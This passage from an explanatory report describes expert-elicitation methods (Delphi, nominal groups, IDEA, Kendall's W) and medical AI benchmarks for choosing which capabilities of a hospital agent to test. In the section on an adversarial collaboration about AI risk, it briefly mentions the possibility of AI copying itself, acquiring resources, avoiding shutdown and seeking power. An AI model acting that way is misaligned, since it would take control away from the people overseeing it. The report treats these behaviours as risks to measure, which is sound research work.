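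Monat's solution is to keep people's general judgements of importance and change the scale. Its ends should be the best and worst values that the person can realistically imagine, regardless of the current options. For agents, a failure rate of 5% might score 0 and a perfect record 10. The agents in the table would then score between 9.6 and 9.8 for reading allergy records but between 4 and 9.8 for converting units, so reading allergy records would hardly affect the choice even with a large weight. A panel also wouldn't have to reset its weights whenever a new agent came out. However, the method relies on experts having the same 5% in mind when they judge importance, so they should be told that figure beforehand.

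The order of the questions can also distort weights. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which swing weights came out too high for minor considerations and too low for major ones. The likely cause is anchoring, in which people start from one value and don't move far enough from it. Sun and colleagues then asked 336 people trade-off questions about choosing an apartment. The weights depended on whether the questions compared everything with the most important feature or with the least important one, and using both reduced the bias. A panel could also compare capabilities both ways, and treat the ranking of any that change places as unsettled.

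### Important and poorly understood

A hospital that already has its agent can't use differences between agents to decide what to test. How much it doesn't know about its own agent matters instead. Nuclear engineers account for this kind of uncertainty with the Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table. A panel lists the physical phenomena that could affect safety in a given scenario, then rates each one for its importance and for how well scientists currently understand it.

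The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses these tables to guide research and develop regulations, according to its *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*. *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise* (Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues, 2008) describes how a panel of seven fire scientists made one for computer models of fires in nuclear plants. The method is especially useful for new reactor designs, which have little operating history. Hummel, Tran and colleagues applied it to molten salt reactors in Canada, where the results could help focus research. The NRC reports that panels for a planned gas-cooled reactor in the United States covered five areas, including graphite and high-temperature materials. One aim was to identify the research the regulator would need before licensing the reactor, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Phenomena Identification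 and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Panel Meeting Summary Report*.

The second rating is useful because a test is worth running only if its result could change the forecast. Suppose the hospital's agent has misread ten allergy records in 10,000 test runs. Its true failure rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. At $500,000 per failure, the expected loss is about $500 per order, with a probable range of $250 to $900.

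The harder capability from the pharmacist's interview is recognising when a potassium result is too odd to act on. Suppose such results turn up in one order in 50, and acting on one costs $200,000 on average. Nobody has tested the agent on them. The panel's best guess is that it would act on 5%, but the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. At 5%, the expected loss is only $200 per order, so a ranking by expected loss would put the allergy record first. But the loss could be anywhere from $40 to $1,200, so testing the agent on odd results could change the forecast more than testing it on the allergy record. It would probably need fewer runs as well, because a few hundred are enough to tell 1% from 30%.

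A panel can use "important and poorly understood" as a rough version of this calculation without the figures. This also keeps the panel from spending its whole budget on the most frightening capabilities, some of which may already have been tested thoroughly. A thoroughly tested capability still belongs in the forecast but, like the finger-pricking blade in the FDA's example, doesn't need another test yet.

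The rule is harder to apply to agents than to reactors. Graphite behaves the same way from year to year, so what engineers learn about it stays useful. Developers keep replacing the models that agents run on, so the panel should rate its knowledge of a particular version and lower the rating whenever the version changes.

On a mixed panel, the pharmacists should rate importance and the AI researchers should rate current knowledge. Having everyone rate both and then averaging the scores would mix informed answers with guesses.

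## Group procedures and expert disagreement

Even if only the pharmacists rate importance, they won't all agree. They could discuss their disagreements as a group, but if the most senior person speaks first, the others may not voice their doubts. Several procedures let experts learn from each other while limiting this kind of pressure.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, an organiser sends experts the same questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and asks the questions again. There may be several rounds. The experts don't need to meet or know who else is taking part.

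Answering alone at first stops experts from anchoring on a colleague's figure. Leaving out names makes it harder to defer to a famous professor and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Written reasons let experts correct each other's facts. As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the rounds can also clear up apparent disagreements, such as when two experts understand a definition differently.

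Anonymity hides who holds a view but not how many people hold it. If a chart shows that 40 of 50 colleagues gave a capability the top rating, an expert who rated it low may raise that rating just to avoid being in the minority.

### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique is for people who can meet. Three American management scholars, Andre Delbecq, Andrew Van de Ven and David Gustafson, introduced it around 1970, partly to stop outspoken people from dominating meetings, according to *Ideometrics*. A session has four main stages:

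1. Everyone spends up to 20 minutes silently writing down ideas.
2. The facilitator goes round the table, taking one idea from each person at a time and recording it word for word, until nobody has any more. Nobody comments on the ideas yet.
3. The group discusses what each idea means, but not how good it is.
4. Everyone votes anonymously, by rating or ranking the ideas.

The silence keeps people's ideas independent, which is also why experts should write their own lists before seeing anyone else's. Taking turns gives a quiet junior pharmacist as many chances to speak as the head of department. The ban on early comments keeps odd suggestions from being dismissed too soon, and because the vote is anonymous, nobody has to oppose the boss in public.

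*How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* gives a recommended maximum of seven people per group. The organisers of a meeting on fungal toxins allowed 40 to 70 minutes per question, and they note in *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research* that groups commonly aim for 15 to 25 ideas. A hospital that wants a list of sixty capabilities would therefore need several sessions, perhaps one for each step of the task.

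*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* rates nominal groups above Delphi for creativity and speed, but adds that several studies found them less accurate and reliable. They are also more prone to groupthink because participants can see each other. Nominal groups are therefore better suited to listing capabilities than to scoring them.

### IDEA and its four questions

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a version of Delphi in which experts discuss their estimates between rounds. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, who can take part by email.

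The experts first research the questions and answer them privately. They may consult anyone except each other. The organiser plots everyone's answers under codenames, and a facilitator leads a discussion of them. The facilitator might ask, for example, what could make the true figure very high or very low. The experts then privately answer again, and the organiser averages these second answers. Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background data until the discussion, because experts may anchor on any number they are shown.

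When the answer is a quantity, each expert answers four questions about it. If the panel wants to know how often the hospital agent acts on a potassium result that is too odd to trust, the questions might be:

1. Out of 1,000 such results, what is the lowest plausible number that the agent would act on?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number is between your lowest and highest?

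The procedure asks for the extremes first to stop people from anchoring on their best guess and to make them think about how things could turn out very well or very badly. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as "between 0 and 1,000". Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is probably outside their own range.

Experts will choose different confidence levels, so the organiser converts all the ranges to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. If *L*, *U* and *B* are the expert's lowest, highest and best figures, *C* is their confidence and *S* is the common level, the new range runs

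**from B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C**

Suppose a pharmacist answers 20, 110 and 50, with 60% confidence, which converts to an 80% range of 10 to 130. The pharmacist sees this range on the chart and can change it in the second round if it looks wrong. Hemming and colleagues cite research by Speirs-Bridge and others in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and an analyst converted the range than when they were asked for an 80% range directly.

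In one of their examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average best guess was 10.16 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, and the true figure was 0.14. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because only three people changed their answers and all but one of the group had initially guessed 0.50 or less. The first-round median was therefore no higher than 0.50.

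Broader evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Hemming and colleagues report that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi made answers more accurate in that tournament. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* also reports better judgements, from a trial in which 76 people in eight groups estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Both trials were about estimating quantities, so they are weaker evidence that discussion helps a panel choose which quantities to estimate.

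### Learning or giving in

Experts' answers may move closer together because the experts have learned something or because they have given in. The starfish example doesn't show which happened. The person with the very high guess was wrong and the majority was roughly right, so good arguments and social pressure would both have pushed the average in the same direction.

Cases where the majority is wrong show more clearly whether experts are learning from each other or conforming. Suppose a hospital has an unpublished report showing that a failure most pharmacists consider rare is actually common, and one panel member has seen similar cases elsewhere. The majority should move towards that person if the experts are learning from each other, but that person will move towards the majority if they are conforming. The organiser could include a few such questions, since the answers are already in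 the hospital's files.

Another test would be to show half the panel only the numbers from the first round and the other half only the reasons. If the people who saw only numbers converge just as much, the arguments probably didn't make much difference. (Simulated experts would be worth testing in this way too, given how closely personas built on the same model agreed after one summary.)

Following the majority can be reasonable, because an expert who learns that eight competent colleagues disagree with them has learned something, even without hearing why. But if they change their answer for that reason, the panel no longer has nine separate opinions, and its agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The organiser should therefore keep the first-round answers and ask anyone who changes theirs to explain why.

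### 272 experts and 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of AI risks between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

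The written comments show that some experts were thinking for themselves. One raised a rating of governments' responsibility and gave a detailed reason. Another complained that colleagues were ignoring how often users deliberately get AI systems to produce toxic content. However, the survey pre-filled people's earlier answers in later rounds, so it was easiest to leave them unchanged. That saved time, but it may have reduced both learning and conformity.

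Experts rated five risks as the most severe: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their average scores were almost identical, from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, but the averages don't show how sharply experts disagreed about the likelihood of a catastrophe. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number of people scoring each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

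All the experts could then choose up to three risks that concerned them most. The choices were widely scattered:

| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of their selections. The leading risk appeared in about twice that share, but nearly three quarters of the experts left it out.

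A panel could produce scattered choices like these even if its members agreed completely about severity, because agreeing on how bad the risks are doesn't settle which to deal with first. Suppose every expert thought that 12 of the 24 risks were equally bad and the rest were trivial. Each expert would have to choose three of the 12 on some other basis, such as which ones they knew most about, and each of the 12 would be chosen by about 25% of the experts.

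The experts seemed to consider more than severity when choosing their top concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among those concerns but 20th for severity. Part of the difference may be because everyone chose top concerns but only specialists scored severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale didn't capture.

A hospital that asks experts to pick three capabilities out of sixty shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a similar spread in their choices. It may be more useful to ask each expert which capabilities they would be unwilling to leave untested, however many there are.

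The study ranked risks rather than capabilities, so a tester couldn't use the results directly. One item, "dangerous capabilities", covers deception, persuasion, weapons design, hacking and more, each of which needs its own tests. Most of the hospital agent's possible mistakes would fall under another, "lack of capability or robustness".

Experts also rated how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of this gap may be due to the scale, because experts can't choose anything higher than "extremely vulnerable". Even so, it is a good reason to check the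 individual answers behind any middling score, which may mean that everyone thinks the item is moderately important, or that half the panel thinks it is vital and the other half doesn't.

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures how closely several experts' rankings match. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every item has the same average rank.

Suppose three experts rank four of the hospital agent's capabilities, with 1 as the most critical:

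| Capability | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping when many orders change at once | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Calculating doses | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Matching orders to patients | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Summarising notes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 3.67 |

The totals would all be 7.5 if the experts' views cancelled out completely. To find W, the analyst squares each total's distance from 7.5 and adds up the results. Here that gives 2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 12.25 = 17. With *m* experts, *n* items and a sum of squares *Q*, the formula is

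**W = 12 × Q / [m² × (n³ − n)]**

which in this case is 12 × 17 / (9 × 60), or about 0.38.

That value is close to what chance would produce, though it may look like moderate agreement. If *m* experts rank items at random, W averages 1/*m*, which is 0.33 for three experts. Comparing the experts in pairs also shows little agreement overall. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, is 0.8 between experts 1 and 2, −0.4 between 1 and 3, and −0.2 between 2 and 3, for an average of 0.07.

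W also doesn't show who disagrees. Without expert 3 it would be 0.90, so two of the experts nearly agree and the third has a very different ranking. With so few experts, it's easier to look at the table than to calculate W. W is more useful for a panel of 30, or for checking whether rankings have moved closer together between rounds.

The average rank hides even more. Two experts ranked "Stopping when many orders change at once" as the most critical capability on the list and expert 3 ranked it as the least critical, which gives it an average rank of 2. Patient matching has the same average, but all three experts placed it in the top three. A hospital with time to test only one of the two can't use the average to choose between them, so it needs to find out why expert 3 disagrees.

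### Four reasons to disagree

Expert 3's ranking could have any of these explanations, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What expert 3 might be thinking | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenario | The agent handles one order at a time, so this will never come up | Write down exactly what the agent can do, then ask again |
| Different definition | "Stopping" means refusing all new orders, which would itself be dangerous | Reword the item |
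| Different evidence | The hospital's software already blocks mass changes | Share the evidence, or test the software |
| Different values | Preventing common injuries matters more than preventing a rare disaster | Record the disagreement and let the hospital's leaders decide |

When two experts disagree, it makes sense to check first whether they are using the same scenario and definition, since a single email might settle that. More testing won't help if they are picturing different agents.

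Researchers in the Saeri study asked experts how severe each risk would be if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. They kept the description short to avoid influencing the answers, but acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. A panel assessing a single agent can avoid most of this ambiguity by specifying the agent's tools, its permissions and who checks its work.

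Terms such as "harm" can be hard to define. One expert in the study asked whether the harm from a biased AI system meant all the harm it did, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants. The alternative to the formula might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. Similarly, two pharmacists may agree that an agent gets one dose in 500 wrong but disagree about how much harm it does, because one compares it with error-free dosing and the other with the dosing of a tired doctor.

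Group procedures work best on disagreements about evidence. An expert who has seen a diluted blood sample cause a false alarm can tell the others about it. Performance weights can help here too, because there is a right answer to score experts against.

Disagreements about values have no correct answer to find. Experts in the study disagreed about who was responsible for preventing harm, and Saeri and colleagues think that more data wouldn't resolve much of this disagreement. One expert argued that blaming AI developers for misuse was like blaming a knife manufacturer for stabbings, while others thought that developers should bear most of the responsibility because they make the key design choices. A domain expert such as a pharmacist has no special authority on these questions. Instead of averaging the experts' answers, the organiser should pass the questions, with the arguments on each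 side, to someone accountable for the decision.

### When discussion changes little

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one held in spring 2023 between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. All of the worried group were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

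The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Even the drop from 25% to 20% doesn't show that the sceptics were persuasive. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. An organiser who saw only the estimates might have attributed the drop to the discussion.

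Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from an earlier tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, but neither specialists nor superforecasters moved the other side much. Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations are a little more positive. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

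The 2023 participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between a worried participant and a sceptic by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

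The 5% is an average over the possible answers. For example, if an event had a one in ten chance of happening and would halve a 20-point gap, but the gap would stay the same if it didn't happen, the average reduction would be one point, or 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them together. Several questions might bring them closer, but the researchers didn't know how the answers were related.

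Much of the disagreement came from the scenario and how the outcome was defined. The two groups had similar expectations about whether AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (88% and 90%). When the question covered the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as a collapse in human wellbeing, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The groups also weighed types of evidence differently. Sceptics relied more on how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted long theoretical arguments.

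The result is more encouraging for someone choosing what to measure than the persistent 20-point gap suggests. Both groups thought tests for dangerous capabilities would be informative, though they disagreed widely about the danger. Progress in many other AI capabilities seemed unlikely to change either group's mind much. A panel may therefore be able to agree on some of the tests even if its members disagree about the forecast.

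Some variables will matter to only one side. The worried group's best questions tended to be about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' best questions were more often about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Keeping only the variables that everyone finds useful would discard the evidence most likely to change each side's mind.

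### The median or the minority

The panel has to turn its opinions into a list of capabilities. One rule is to have everyone rate each capability from 1 to 10 and keep those with a median rating of, say, 7 or more. Another is to keep any capability that a minority flags with a good reason.

The median rule is a majority vote. With nine experts, the median reaches 7 only if at least five give a 7 or higher. This protects the list from one expert's strange ideas, but it also removes anything only a few experts understand.

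To see how much this matters, imagine a list of sixty capabilities, of which ten are truly critical. Each of nine experts, judging independently, has a 40% chance of recognising a critical capability and a 5% chance of flagging one that isn't. On average, the rules would give these results:

| Rule | Critical capabilities kept, out of 10 | Others kept, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At least five experts flag it | 2.7 | 0.0 |
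| At least two experts flag it | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| At least one expert flags it | 9.9 | 18.5 |

The majority rule misses most of the critical capabilities because each expert flags a given one less than half the time. If each expert recognised 80% of them, a majority would keep 9.8 out of 10 and the choice of rule would hardly matter. The evidence on what experts overlook suggests that the real figure may be closer to 40%, at least for the less obvious capabilities.

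The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Keeping an unnecessary capability means running an extra test, while leaving out a critical one allows whatever harm the test would have prevented. With these invented figures, the majority rule is best only if missing a critical capability is less than about one and a half times as bad as running an unnecessary test. Requiring two experts is best from there up to about 26 times, and above that, keeping any capability that even one expert flags is best. For a failure that could kill a patient, the ratio is likely to be much higher than 26.

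The one-expert rule would produce a list of about 28 capabilities, too many for a hospital that can thoroughly test only ten. The hospital could first check each one quickly, perhaps with 20 simulated orders, and thoroughly test only those that look worrying or that the quick check can't settle. It should also require any expert who wants to keep a capability to describe a specific failure and how it would hurt someone. This takes five minutes and would weed out many vague worries. As with AI company staff, a minority should be able to add capabilities but not remove them.

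Larger panels need a higher bar for flagging a capability. The chance that at least one expert will flag a given capability that doesn't matter is 37% with nine experts and 68% with 22. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* examines a similar problem, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member's mistake determines the outcome for everyone. One solution it discusses is for each member to allow for this in advance, as sensible bidders do at an auction because the winner has often overestimated the prize. Experts who know that a single flag is enough should likewise be a little more reluctant to flag a capability.

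The median is still reasonable for numerical estimates, where a lone outlier is usually a mistake. The starfish group's one wild guess pulled the average up to 10.16, which would not have happened with a median. But when a panel is making a list, an outlier may come from the only person who has seen that failure happen.

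## How professionals mark costly failures in tests of AI

Several teams that build AI tests have asked professionals which mistakes matter. This work is best documented in medicine, where clinicians have checked lists of tasks, written marking criteria and rated how much harm particular errors could do.

### A list of medical tasks

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) put together 35 benchmarks in *MedHELM* to cover clinicians' everyday work. The researchers and one clinician first sorted tasks from a published review into a list of 98, then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to check it. The clinicians rated the list's completeness 4.21 out of 5 on average, but their 107 comments led the researchers to expand it to 121 tasks. Some of the growth may come from redefining tasks, but it fits the earlier evidence that experts can think a list is nearly complete when it isn't.

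The survey didn't cover how much harm a mistake in each task could do. The finished list includes both checking drug interactions and explaining insurance bills, and a model's average score gives all 35 benchmarks equal weight. The nine models that Bedi and colleagues tested in early 2025 mostly did best at communicating with patients and writing notes, and did worse on some other benchmarks, including one for calculating medical values from a patient's notes. That benchmark would matter a great deal to a hospital whose agent works out doses, but it makes up one thirty-fifth of the average.

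### Points for good and bad answers

Physicians wrote the marking criteria for HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version that other researchers can run, credits 262 physicians across 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

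A rubric (a list of marking criteria) can show importance through points, with positive points for things a good answer includes and negative points for dangerous ones. Suppose someone with kidney disease writes that they feel weak and their heart is fluttering, which could mean a dangerously high potassium level. An invented rubric might mark three answers like this:

| Criterion | Points | Brief answer | Thorough, but misses the emergency | Thorough, with one dangerous suggestion |
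|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them to get emergency care | +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Asks which medicines they take | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Explains how kidney disease affects potassium | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses plain language | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests questions for their doctor | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommends a potassium supplement | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| **Total out of 28** | | **14 (50%)** | **18 (64%)** | **20 (71%)** |

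The brief answer is the safest but gets the lowest score. The rubric's author clearly thought emergency care mattered most, but the minor criteria together are worth more points. Changing the two largest values to +15 and −15 would put the brief answer first, but adding a few more minor criteria would reverse that. It would be more robust to fail any answer that misses the emergency or recommends the supplement, whatever else it gets right.

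According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), long answers have an advantage in practice too, because they have more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI now deducts points for length beyond 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Professional, a 2026 version about clinicians' work, the deduction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. Bedi and colleagues make a related criticism of the original HealthBench, that its criteria reward exhaustive, cautious answers.

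GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional in September 2026, after adjustment for length. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access had scored 43.7 when the test came out, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model gives a good answer in ordinary use, but they are more useful for telling models apart. On another version, HealthBench Consensus, the five models OpenAI compared all scored between 95.1 and 95.6, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing from a new model's score on it.

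GPT-4.1, a language model, originally marked the answers in HealthBench. Its judgements matched physicians' about as closely as physicians matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This may be a low bar, because when Bedi and colleagues had clinicians rate the same answers to medical tasks, agreement between them averaged only 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Matching physicians' marks also doesn't show that the physicians wrote the right criteria.

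### Rating the harm of each action

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had physicians rate possible actions instead of writing criteria. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists. Eight language models suggested things a doctor might do in each case, both sensible and not. The researchers merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings:

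| Rating | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | None assigned |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe |

For appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time. That band still leaves room for disagreement about harm. Physicians who rated an action 7, 8 and 9 would agree that a doctor should do it, but disagree about whether forgetting it could do mild, moderate or severe harm.

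Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise downgraded it to moderate. If each physician has an 80% chance of recognising a severe error, and they judge independently, all three will recognise it only 51% of the time. The rule makes sense for scoring models because it stops one unusually worried physician from inflating a model's error rate. But a hospital choosing what to test is better off with the earlier rule of keeping anything that one or two experts flag.

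The physicians' ratings also didn't determine how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. NOHARM's main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they produced stable rankings of the models. Stability is a good reason to use the weights in a leaderboard, but it doesn't mean physicians would accept one severe error to avoid 25 mild ones.

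### Errors of omission

Wu and colleagues have since added results for models released in 2026. They tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

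These rates assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and does nothing else, so they don't measure actual injury. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. Recommending nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

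*IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, found a similar pattern. Six models averaged 0.79 to 2.28 for harm from omissions, where higher is worse, but no more than 0.61 for harm from doing the wrong thing. Claude Opus graded the answers, including its own, and had the lowest omission score. Its ranking is therefore questionable, but favouritism towards itself wouldn't explain why the other five also did worse on omissions.

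These results are another reason to list things the agent must remember to do, such as repeating a potassium test. Omissions are also harder for a human reviewer to catch. A pharmacist reviewing orders on a screen can see a dose that is ten times too high, but nothing on the screen shows that a blood test is missing.

People also omit things, even with an AI's help. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had included all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers. A hospital therefore can't assume that an agent's good suggestions will reach the patient.

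NOHARM may miss some omissions. If none of the eight language models suggested an action, physicians probably never rated it, and omitting it would not lower a model's score. *No-Harm-Jury*, a benchmark from November 2026, relies on language models even more, replacing the physicians who rate harm with a panel of models. This makes testing much cheaper, but it again depends on AI systems to identify what AI systems overlook.

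### Failures in other professions

Outside medicine, professionals have mostly judged whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared each AI system's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. When GPT-5's work lost, other experts rated how bad it was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", 26% were "bad", and nearly half were "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human expert's.

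Catastrophic failures can matter a great deal even if they are only 3% of GPT-5's losses. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these failures are at most about 1.8% of all its work. A human expert's work cost an average of $361 per task, and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar. A company that used GPT-5's work without checking it would save about $360 per task. At the 1.8% rate, it would lose more than it saved if the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates of savings don't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

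The true share of catastrophes could be higher or lower than 1.8%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But the experts rated severity only when GPT-5 lost, so they could have missed catastrophic mistakes in work that won, such as a ruinous clause in a well-presented contract. They also didn't rate the severity of human experts' mistakes, so we can't tell whether humans make fewer catastrophic ones. The category ranges from insulting a customer to causing physical harm.

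GDPval's occupations also aren't necessarily dangerous, because the researchers selected them mainly by total wages. Someone looking for dangerous occupations could use O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In O*NET's *Work Context Questionnaire*, workers rate the "consequence of error" in their job, meaning how serious a mistake would be if it weren't easy to correct. The average rating across 894 occupations is 3.03 out of 5, according to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a compilation of O*NET data.

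Singulariki also quotes a different wording, about how serious the result would "usually" be. A pharmacist might answer the two versions differently, because their worst mistake could kill someone but their usual one only delays a prescription. In either version, the worker rates the whole job, so the pharmacist gives a single rating that covers both calculating doses and answering the phone. The ratings could help a regulator decide which occupations to examine first, but not which capabilities to test within them.

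### Consistency and severity

A rare failure hardly changes an average score, however much harm it does. An agent that gives a fatal dose in ten of 1,000 orders scores 99%, the same as one that makes a spelling mistake in ten. Performance on difficult cases can also be much worse than the average suggests. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were unreliable in emergencies.

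Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured some of what averages leave out. They tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of customer service for an airline, and ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

**(2p − 1)²**

Consistency on a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is its average consistency across tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, while another has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is about 0.36 over many runs. A hospital using the first agent can have a pharmacist do the two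 tasks it always fails, but a hospital using the second would have to check all its work.

Consistency was low across all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Many were also sensitive to small changes in the wording of the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, even though the models had become much more capable.

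Their safety score for the airline agents depends on how often an agent breaks a rule, such as by issuing the wrong refund, and how serious this is:

**safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)**

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a low-severity violation in 4%. With NOHARM's weights for severe and mild errors, the first agent would be rated six times as bad as the second. Neither set of weights comes from asking professionals how much harm the errors do. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, a language model also decided which violations were serious.

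Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which may be the best decision in their study. They explain that averaging safety with other qualities could hide rare catastrophes, so they treat it as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet.

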